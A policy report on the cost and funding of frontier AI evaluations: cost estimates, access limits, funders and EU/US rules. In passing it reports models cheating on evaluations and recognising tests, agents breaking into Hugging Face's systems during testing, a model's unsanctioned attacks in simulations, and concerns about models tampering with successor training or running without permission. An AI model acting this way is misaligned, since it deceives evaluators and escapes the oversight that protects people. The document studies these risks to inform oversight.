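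*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes one of the newest attempts to forecast an agent's scores. A language model sees the scores from the first 5 to 20% of the agent's budget and predicts a range for the best score at later points. Some versions also give it the task description and notes from the run. The test compares GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with a curve-fitting program.

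Even a good result from this design would be limited evidence. The design needs at least three scored attempts before the forecast, so it suits tasks with gradual progress, such as making a program faster, but not tasks where the first sign of ability is complete success. The main accuracy measure also excludes runs that never improve after the forecast and forecasts far outside the range of the early scores, so errors in practice could be larger than measured. For now, cheap runs are better for choosing which tasks to give a large budget than for replacing the expensive runs.

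### Cheaper tokens and graders

Prompt caching and batch discounts lower the price without changing the test, although the batch discount hardly helps agents. An evaluator can also switch to a cheaper grader, though not to a cheaper model under test. For PaperBench, Hugging Face puts the cost of grading one paper at $66 with o3-mini and about $830 with o1. Grading all 20 papers would cost $1,320 with o3-mini and about $16,600 with o1, and the o1 total is twice the cost of the agent's own model calls.

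A cheap grader may be consistently too generous or too strict. To correct for this, a person or a stronger model can regrade a random sample:

> corrected score = cheap grader's average + average of (careful grade − cheap grade) in the sample

If the cheap grader gives an overall score of 62% and the sample shows that this is 4 points too high, the corrected score is 58%. Ling and colleagues warn that a grader with good average accuracy can still be wrong on particular kinds of task, so the sample has to cover each kind that matters. The correction has its own sampling error.

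### Reusing other people's runs

Organisations often pay to repeat tests that others have already run on the same models, because the earlier evaluators published only a final score. *Every Eval Ever*, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, gives evaluators a common format for sharing detailed results. It includes software that checks files and converts records from popular testing tools, including AISI's Inspect. By April 2026, its public repository on Hugging Face held results from dozens of contributors.

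Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, because using a result twice only halves the cost per use, and difficulty filters save at least as much. But reuse also works for tests that are hard to shrink, such as those in which agents train models, and it loses no evidence if the model and setup are the same. Other ways to save, including Ndzomga's filter and Shi and colleagues' classifiers, also depend on shared records. Ndzomga recommends publishing these in one simple file with a row for each agent and task.

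Someone still has to pay for the first test of each new model, which is the test that matters before a release. Evaluators also can't publish everything. METR keeps its tasks private so that models don't learn the answers in training, and full records of tests on hacking or weapons could help people misuse a model.

The savings below don't simply multiply. For instance, the outcomes of medium-difficulty tasks are probably the hardest to predict, so early stopping would save less after a difficulty filter has selected those tasks.

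| Measure | Saving | Evidence | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | 100 to 200 times | HELM, 2023 | Wrong order for close or much newer models |
| Difficulty filter for agents | 2 to 3.5 times | Seven benchmarks (Ndzomga) | Drops tasks that only a new model can solve |
| Predicting other benchmarks | Cost of each skipped test | 27 models, median error 4.8 points after five tests | Misses an unusual strength |
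| Sequential testing | About half in the example, less in close cases | Statistical theory | Wrong verdict if the stopping rule changes midway |
| *AgentAssay* | 5 to 20 times, as advertised | Three scenarios, 7,605 cheap trials (Bhardwaj) | Mistakes changed behaviour for changed ability |
| Testing stage by stage | 40 short runs instead of about 61,000 long ones | Mathematical bound (Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues) | False assurance if agents keep progress or find another route |
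| Early stopping | 13 to 26% of steps | Three benchmarks (Shi and colleagues) | Counts late successes as failures |
| Staged budgets | Up to 48% of tokens in the example | Calculation | Hides reliability at high budgets |
| Forecasts from short runs | 80 to 95% of a run's budget, if they work | Early experiments | Misses late breakthroughs or slowdowns |
| Cheaper grader | 92% of grading cost on PaperBench | Cost comparison (Hugging Face) | Consistent grading bias |
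| Reusing results | Full cost of each repeat | Shared repository, saving not measured | Results from a different model version or scaffold |

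## What does a complete assessment of one model cost?

No evaluator seems to have published an itemised bill for testing one frontier model. A rough calculation from the unit costs in the earlier sections puts a fairly broad assessment at $132,000 to $258,000. Tokens and rented chips for the runs make up 20 to 28% of that. Almost all the rest is labour, and more of that labour goes into building the tests than into running them.

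### An itemised estimate

The calculation assumes an outside evaluator that pays for its own tokens, tests one finished model, and uses each test on ten models before the test stops being useful. The assessment covers hacking, software work and AI research.

| Item | Basis | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks | 80 tasks × 10 runs × $10 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Long software tasks | 1,000 runs × $10 to $50 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
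| Simulated company network | 12 runs × $168 to $429 | $2,000 | $5,100 |
| AI research problems | 6 passes × $1,000 to $1,700 | $6,000 | $10,200 |
| *All runs* | | *$26,000* | *$73,300* |
| Staff | 10 person-weeks at $120 an hour | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Building the tests | a tenth of the full cost | $58,000 | $136,300 |
| **Total** | | **$132,000** | **$257,600** |

The $10 for a cybersecurity run is AISI's average from March 2026, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The thousand software runs match the number METR routinely does, but the price of $10 to $50 per run is an assumption, and it accounts for most of the range in the cost of the runs. The network runs are priced at the median costs of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. The research problems are those in RE-Bench, and their price includes chips and tokens.

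Ten person-weeks is a modest allowance for four tests, since METR's software tests alone probably take 2.4 to 8.

The cost of building the tests breaks down as follows:

| Work | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 80 cybersecurity tasks | $68,000 | $163,200 |
| Writing 170 software tasks | $144,500 | $346,800 |
| Timing people on the software tasks | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Building the simulated network | $288,000 | $576,000 |
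| Expert attempts at the research problems | $29,800 | $76,700 |
| **Total** | **$580,300** | **$1,362,700** |

Each task takes 17 hours to write, at $50 an hour in the low column and $120 in the high one. The network's range comes from a team of three to six people working for five months. The last row uses Hugging Face's count of 71 expert attempts at RE-Bench. At eight hours each, the attempts take 568 hours of paid work. People get the same chips as the agents, so the attempts also use between 568 and 3,408 H100-hours. The row excludes the work of designing the seven problems.

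A government doing a full risk assessment would also want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or manipulate people on a large scale, but unit prices for those tests are much harder to find. The estimate also omits office costs, management and any grading by a second model.

### What moves the total

Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Total | Largest part |
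|---|---|---|
| None | $132,000–$258,000 | Building the tests |
| Ten times the token budget | $294,000–$780,000 | Runs, especially on software tasks |
| 299 runs on the simulated network | $180,000–$381,000 | Runs, especially on the network |
| Five versions of the model | $332,000–$647,000 | Staff (low), runs (high) |
| A second full test after release | $182,000–$355,000 | Staff (low), runs (high) |
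| Tests last for three models, not ten | $267,000–$576,000 | Building the tests |
| 20 purchased software flaws, shared by ten models | $232,000–$458,000 | Building the tests |

With ten times the token budget, the software runs alone would cost $100,000 to $500,000. This is probably an overestimate, because successful runs stop early. The calculation raises the budget only for the software runs, because the network runs succeeded and RE-Bench limits the agent's time. If the success rate kept rising as it did in AISI's example, well past the 50 million tokens that AISI tried in March, a tenfold budget would add about 18 percentage points.

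If a model fails all 299 runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Those runs would cost about $3,000 on an ordinary cybersecurity task at $10 per run, but $50,000 to $128,000 on the network. The evaluator pays the full amount only if the model keeps failing.

Some evaluators favor testing several versions of a model because they think a test just before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before the public gets it. For example, a misaligned model might try to tamper with its successor's training. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has written that such a model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already", according to Axios.

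The five-version row assumes a complete set of runs for each version and five person-weeks for every version after the first, so each extra version costs $50,000 to $97,000. A second test after release costs the same. An evaluator may need one if a better scaffold appears or if the time before release was too short to finish the work.

Testing many versions of a model can cost more than training it. Hugging Face gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 small research models whose developers saved 154 versions of each. Running a standard set of tests on all 2,464 versions could cost more than the training did. For frontier models, evaluation still costs far less than training. If a model costs $50 million to train, an evaluator would have to test roughly 500 to 1,000 versions to spend as much.

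The changes also multiply each other's effect on the cost of runs. Testing five versions with ten times the token budget brings the total to between $1.1 million and $3.3 million, and runs make up 82 to 91% of it. Whether salaries or tokens cost more therefore depends on the token budget and the number of versions tested.

### Checking the estimate against published figures

The closest published figures are contract values and funding requests. They cover several models, and usually work other than testing, so they can only show whether the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

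The largest contract comes from the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The office invited bids for technical help with assessing the models' risks. The tender was worth €9,080,000 across six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the weapons lot at €1.8 million and the cyberattack lot at €2 million. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the weapons lot and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

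The cyberattack lot is the easier one to compare. In the estimate, the cybersecurity tasks and the network cost $356,000 to $739,000 to build. Testing ten models on them would add $100,000 to $131,000 for runs, and $240,000 for staff if half of each model's ten person-weeks went on this part, for a total of $0.7 million to $1.1 million. The Commission's €2 million is about two to three times as much, even before converting euros to dollars. Some of the difference is because the contractor also has to run workshops on how the risks might arise and cover its overheads. The number of models it will test could also be well above or below ten.

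Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, commissioned a review of AISI's methods for assessing risk. This much smaller contract covered expert time and involved no model runs. The bids ranged from £63,542.92 to £64,000, so reviewing the methods cost more than the ten person-weeks of staff time in the estimate for testing a model.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports from 2025 on the abilities of particular models or groups of models. Dividing $5 million by nine gives about $556,000 per report, two to four times the estimate. This figure is closer to an upper limit than to the actual cost of a report, because the money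 would also pay for research on new tests and for measuring the time horizons of models that never got their own report. The $5 million is also what METR hoped to raise, which may differ from what it spent.

Cottier guessed in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". This is consistent with the $1.2 million to $2.3 million an evaluator would spend testing nine models a year at the estimated cost per model. But Cottier gave no breakdown, so his figure is only weak support for the estimate.

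Attackers used $600,000 worth of model credits through the evaluator METR's account before anyone there noticed, according to The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*. That is more than eight times the high estimate for one model's runs. METR said that its access was free, so it received no bill that might have alerted it, and that staff were used to odd error messages because they often ran large evaluations. This suggests that METR itself uses a lot of tokens, but an organisation that paid for its tokens would probably have caught the theft sooner.

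Adding a single test can greatly raise the cost of an assessment. ARC Prize's twelve passes through ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra had a published cost of about $358,500, more than the high estimate for the entire assessment. Even one pass at the best standard setting would add $26,000, doubling the low estimate for runs.

### Assessments that don't fit the price of one model

Some recent assessments examine a whole company, which makes a cost per model less meaningful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR tested models that the companies shared, but it also used information about the companies' safeguards and results from an exercise in which testers worked from inside a company. It intends to repeat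 the assessment periodically, independent of model releases. The cost would depend on the number of companies and the frequency of the reports, so a developer that released six models in a year might cost little more to assess than one that released two.

Incident investigations are another example. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor investigated, and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If all three had worked on nothing else for the roughly six weeks after the breach, their time would have cost $86,400 at $120 an hour. That is an upper limit for their labour and excludes any model use. An investigation like this requires the developer's records but no new test suite.

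### Is cost a barrier to independent testing?

Hugging Face and AISI draw different conclusions from similar prices. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It says that if only the developers can afford reliable results on the most expensive tests, outside checks will become partial or disappear unless someone subsidises them. A month earlier, AISI wrote that higher token budgets don't make the cost of a run unmanageable, and that the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. It did expect cybersecurity tests to need more and more resources.

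Both can be right because they apply to different buyers. For a government, or for a developer that has just trained a frontier model, the estimated total is small. Hugging Face puts the cost of training such a model at $50 million to $100 million and agrees that the cost of evaluation still looks negligible by comparison. The $132,000 to $258,000 would be 0.1 to 0.5% of the training cost. Even the $3.3 million for five versions at ten times the token budget would be about 3 to 7%.

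A university group with a grant of $100,000 a year couldn't pay for one assessment at the low estimate, even with the whole grant. If it used public tests and had students do the work, it would pay only for the runs, which cost $26,000 to $73,000 per model, or about a quarter to three quarters of the grant. Comparing several models would cost more. Hugging Face gives the example of comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each, which would cost more than $150,000. It also points out that a single GAIA pass can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

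Developers also pay less for the same runs. If serving a model costs 15% of its list price, as Anthropic's reported margin suggests, a developer with spare chips could do the estimate's runs for about $5,000 to $15,000. Free tokens would save an outside evaluator 19 to 27% of the total, but it would still have to pay for staff, rented chips and building tests. METR already gets free tokens from some developers, and it still sought millions of dollars for each area of its work.

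A group that can't afford a test when a model comes out could wait for prices to fall. Cottier cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, though this may not continue. At the slowest rate, runs that cost $73,300 today would cost about $8,100 in a year. Waiting would be acceptable for academic research on what models can do, but the results would come too late to inform a decision about release, and by then the same fall in price would have put the capability within reach of many more people. Cottier sees this as a reason to pay for expensive tests early, since they show which capabilities will soon be cheap.

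For evaluators with enough money, access may be the tighter limit. Suppose an evaluator has five days before a release to make 800 cybersecurity runs, each capped at 50 million tokens. If every run reached the cap, the model would have to process about 5.6 million tokens a minute without a break. If the average run used a fifth of that, the rate would still be over a million a minute. Testers often get shared, rate-limited connections that may not allow this, and a larger grant doesn't raise the rate limit.

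Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, sees the underlying problem as developers choosing whether to give outsiders access at all. Chan told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks are all "downstream of this problem", and that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This seems right for the testing windows and connections, but it explains less about the expense, since most of the estimated total is labour that an evaluator would have to pay for whatever access it had.

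A developer can also restrict what an evaluator publishes, however much the evaluator spends. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in the autumn of 2026 so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it. Another team couldn't reproduce the assessment without Anthropic's permission, even with a larger budget.

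## Who pays for the tests now, and what do the rules say?

Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test frontier models, donors fund METR, and developers fund their own test teams and some outside work. Anyone testing a closed model before its release also needs the developer to grant access. The European Union can legally demand access to a model, while federal testing in the United States depends on voluntary agreements.

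### Who pays the staff and who supplies the tokens

AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million but did not say over what period, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spent the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

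Only part of that pays for capability evaluations. AISI also studies safeguards, publishes software and helps fund outside research. Total funding for its Alignment Project, a grant programme with several funders, had reached £27 million by February 2026, when the programme announced 60 projects. It is unclear from the average cost per run that AISI published in March whether developers give it a discount.

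The American counterpart is a small centre within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding, gives the previous year's amounts as $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the $10 million at about one eighth of the British institute's budget.

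At $120 an hour, $10 million would pay about 40 full-time staff for a year and leave nothing for tokens, chips or new tests. Building one simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy would use roughly 3 to 6% of the $10 million.

The EU's AI Office relies partly on contractors, and its tender for help with assessing risks was worth €9.08 million. METR also has a contract with the office to advise on methods for assessing loss of control. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income.

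Most of METR's income comes from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several large foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. It has taken no money from AI companies, and according to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times the US centre's annual budget, and nearly five times the $15 million that METR had said its three main areas of work could use in 2026. Donors may pay the money over several years, so it isn't an annual budget. METR's website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, apart from its leaders and policy staff. At $250,000 a year each, or about $120 an hour, those 32 people would cost $8 million a year. The commitments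 would cover that for almost nine years, so METR presumably plans to grow or to spend much more on tests.

METR does accept compute from developers, and says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens.

Epoch AI accepts paid work from developers. Its *Support us* page lists clients including xAI, for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. It also lists METR, for a software engineering benchmark, so some of the money that donors give METR pays for work at Epoch AI.

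Commercial testing firms disclose less. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, the largest with 226 challenges. Irregular credited OpenAI's commitment to testing for the depth of the work, but did not disclose in its report whether OpenAI paid a fee or supplied the tokens.

A developer's own team has the simplest finances. The developer pays the salaries and supplies the tokens at the cost of serving the model.

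| Evaluator | Who pays the staff | Who supplies the tokens | Latest amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK taxpayers | Developers give access, payment terms unclear | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | Developers give access, payment terms unclear | $10 million a year |
| EU AI Office and its contractors | EU budget | Unclear | €9.08 million tender |
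| METR | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Developers, many of them free | $71 million in commitments over six months |
| Epoch AI | Donors and clients, including developers | Unclear | – |
| Irregular | Undisclosed for GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed for GPT-6 Astra | – |
| Developers' own teams | The developer | The developer, at the cost of serving | – |

### What free access is worth

Free tokens would save an outside evaluator roughly a quarter of the estimated cost of a complete assessment. If longer runs raised the token budget tenfold, the saving would be about 64 to 76%. Evaluators that do the long runs needed to find a new model's limits therefore gain the most from free access and would have the most trouble replacing it.

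If serving costs 15% of the list price, as Anthropic's reported margin suggests, giving an evaluator $100,000 of free tokens costs the developer $15,000, or less if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

The same calculation applies to a much larger gift from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised up to £200 million in model credits to the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury announced the lab with £100 million of public money. If the credits count tokens at list price and OpenAI's costs resemble Anthropic's, the credits would cost the companies at most about £30 million to provide. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it won't mainly be evaluating the companies' models. But the credits would make it the second public body, after AISI, to depend on the companies for computation.

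### The limits that come with access

A developer that grants access also decides when it starts, how long it lasts and how many tokens can pass through the connection each minute. Axios reported in July 2026 that some access periods had shrunk from weeks to days and that testers soon reached the limits on shared connections.

These limits determine how much a test can prove. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model can't do a dangerous task, and the connection can process one million tokens a minute, day and night. Each run uses 50 million tokens, and every run fails. The last column gives the highest success rate still plausible under the 95% rule used earlier for repeated failures.

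| Testing window | Testers sharing equally | Tokens per tester | Possible runs | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1 | 21.6 billion | 432 | 0.7% |
| 15 days | 4 | 5.4 billion | 108 | 2.7% |
| 5 days | 1 | 7.2 billion | 144 | 2.1% |
| 5 days | 4 | 1.8 billion | 36 | 8.0% |

An attacker with an 8% chance of success per attempt has a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. So the evaluator in the last row could report 36 consecutive failures without ruling out a serious danger.

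More money wouldn't help that evaluator. 1.8 billion tokens cost only about $700 to $2,200 at the prices in the earlier examples of long runs, which ranged from 39 cents to $1.20 per million tokens. The developer could solve the problem by raising the rate limit or granting access sooner. It could also exclude cached tokens from the limit, which would allow many more runs because those tokens make up nearly all the input in a long run.

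A short window also leaves less time to check results. METR is trying to speed up its routine, but review is becoming more necessary. AISI found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, and Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and getting better at recognising tests. An evaluator with five days may finish the runs without knowing which successes were genuine.

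Chan complains that evaluators have to stay on developers' good side. Even if a developer never makes a threat, an evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its report or accept a short testing window without protest, and readers can't easily tell whether it has done so.

Companies have also voluntarily given evaluators very deep access. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received nonpublic information about how the companies use them. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and later spent another three weeks testing OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research. At $120 an hour, the labour for both exercises would cost about $43,000. Any evaluator could raise that amount, but none could do the work without the companies'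 permission.

Apollo Research would go further and place evaluators at developers during training. The evaluators could test models much earlier, probably on the developer's own chips and at the cost of serving the model. But they would depend on the developer for their workplace as well as their tokens, so the terms for publishing results and ending the arrangement would matter even more.

### Testing without permission

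An evaluator can avoid most of this by testing a model that anyone can use. Evaluators need no permission to test open-weight models. For example, AISI and the US centre jointly tested the cybersecurity abilities of Kimi K3.

The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. An evaluator who can test only open-weight models would therefore learn of a new ability several months after it first appeared in a closed model.

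Once a closed model is on sale, an evaluator can buy tokens without needing an agreement with the developer, but the results come too late to influence the release. The public version also has safeguards that can hide what the model can do, as they did when Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure what the model can do without safeguards, an evaluator needs a version that only the developer can supply.

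### The case for making developers pay

Developers create the risk and earn the revenue, so it seems fair that they should pay for the tests. They can also afford it, since testing a frontier model costs far less than training one. Fees would rise as developers release more models, whereas a public budget or grant stays the same. Epoch AI's contracts with xAI and Anthropic show that at least one research organisation considers such work acceptable.

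Donors now pay for work that benefits developers directly. METR's 2026 publications include evaluations of two models before release, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the two exercises on monitoring systems. OpenAI and Anthropic received expert criticism of their products, while charities and private donors paid for nearly all the labour.

The objection to developers paying for evaluations is that they usually also choose the evaluator, so a strict firm may lose its next contract to a lenient one. Even an honest firm would look less credible, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been lenient to keep its contract. METR argues that independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it choose the most promising projects. Its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

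As a compromise, METR accepts free tokens from developers but refuses their money. This makes sense because if a developer withdrew its tokens, METR would find it harder to test that developer's models but could still pay its staff and work on other companies' models. If the developer had been paying salaries, METR might also have to dismiss people. The arrangement protects METR only partly, though, because its most valuable work is on unreleased models from a handful of companies, and losing access to one company's models would leave a large gap.

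### The case for public or pooled money

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues for a stronger public evaluator in the United States. It describes CAISI's funding as precarious and its budget as roughly a tenth of the British institute's, but credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations that earned the trust of industry and government. Test results benefit even people who will never buy the model, so private customers have little reason to pay for them. A government can also protect classified information about weapons and attacks more easily than a charity can.

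Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. A developer benefits from publicly funded tests because a favourable result from a government is more credible than one from a firm the developer hired, and because taxpayers bear the cost.

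But a publicly funded evaluator depends on the government. A November 2026 Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

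Critics told the Associated Press that politics could change or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps a larger budget. Both could happen. If the purpose is to inform the public, a larger budget would not make up for unpublished results, though officials could still use those results in their own decisions.

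AISI's position is more secure, but it too is part of a government with other aims. In the package that gave AISI £120 million, the government also promoted British AI companies and welcomed the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic as a vote of confidence in the country. A ministry that wants investment from developers has some reason to avoid a public quarrel with them. AISI has nevertheless published unwelcome findings about both companies' models, including unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations.

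Pooled funding is meant to keep any single payer from having too much influence. METR, for example, has many donors and could probably survive losing any one of them. But donors can change their priorities, and they have given a large sum to one organisation, which helps little if a second evaluator is needed to check the first. Funding could also be pooled through a levy on developers, with an independent body choosing the evaluators. Developers would pay in proportion to the testing they make necessary, but couldn't reward a lenient tester. At the high estimate of $258,000 per assessment, two independent assessments of each of 20 models a year would cost about $10 million, as much as the US centre's whole budget.

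Who funds an evaluator still seems to matter less than who controls access and publication. Donors fund METR and taxpayers fund the US centre, yet both have findings that the public can't read. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment, and the centre stopped publishing its reports. Different funding would not have changed either outcome unless it came with a right to publish.

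### What European rules require

The EU has the most detailed rules on resources for testing. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed at least the chapter on safety and security, but Meta declined that summer.

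Developers that sign the safety chapter commit to giving evaluation teams adequate computation, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, all of which raise the cost of agent tests. But the code sets no minimum in dollars, tokens or chip hours, so much depends on how the AI Office interprets "adequate". A developer might consider 10 million tokens per run enough, although AISI's agents needed more for some tasks.

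The code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could matter because few organisations can run these tests, and METR already skips some models for lack of capacity.

The code requires developers, after release, to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. This would remove the token bill and the problem of refusals, but not the cost of the evaluators' staff. The developer publishes the criteria for choosing who gets access.

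Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts to do the work, and it can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

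The article doesn't settle who pays for the tokens. It leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules. The direct cost would be manageable either way, since the runs for one model are estimated to cost less than 1% of the AI Office's €9.08 million tender. Rate limits and time matter more, because access that permits only 36 long runs could satisfy a formal request and still leave the office unable to answer its question.

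Article 92 is also a tool for investigations, not a routine test before every release, so a developer could release several models before the AI Office first used it. The office must give reasons for its request and may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

### What American rules require

State laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how much outside evaluators helped assess its risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this requirement by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and does not require developers to pay for outside capability tests.

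SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could eventually give researchers cheap access to chips. The plan depends on money from the state legislature. Once built, the cluster would help only with tests of open-weight models and tests in which agents train models, because evaluators can't run closed models on it.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. Because the duty falls on developers, they will presumably hire and pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits. That would make developers a regular source of funding, but auditors might compete for their business by being lenient. An audit also may not include a capability evaluation, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework by reading records and interviewing staff.

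At the federal level, testing is voluntary. The US centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let the government evaluate models before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research, a service role that gives it no power to compel anyone.

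The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished as of 10 September, so outsiders couldn't check whether it set any minimum for evaluators' time, access or computation. Later that month President Trump asked developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

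In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate discussion draft that Obernolte led with Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported. That is ten times the centre's current budget and more than AISI's planned £60 million. An authorisation only sets a ceiling or a target, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

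| Rule | Does it require outside tests? | What must the developer provide? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, with exceptions | Adequate computation for evaluation teams, free access for some outsiders after release | The developer for computation, staff costs left open |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office may run its own | Access on request | Left open for tokens, the Commission for its contractors |
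| California SB 53 | No | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role | – |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Safety frameworks and incident reports | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028, not necessarily capability tests | An independent audit | Presumably the developer |
| US federal agreements | No, they are voluntary | Access on agreed terms | Taxpayers for the centre's staff |
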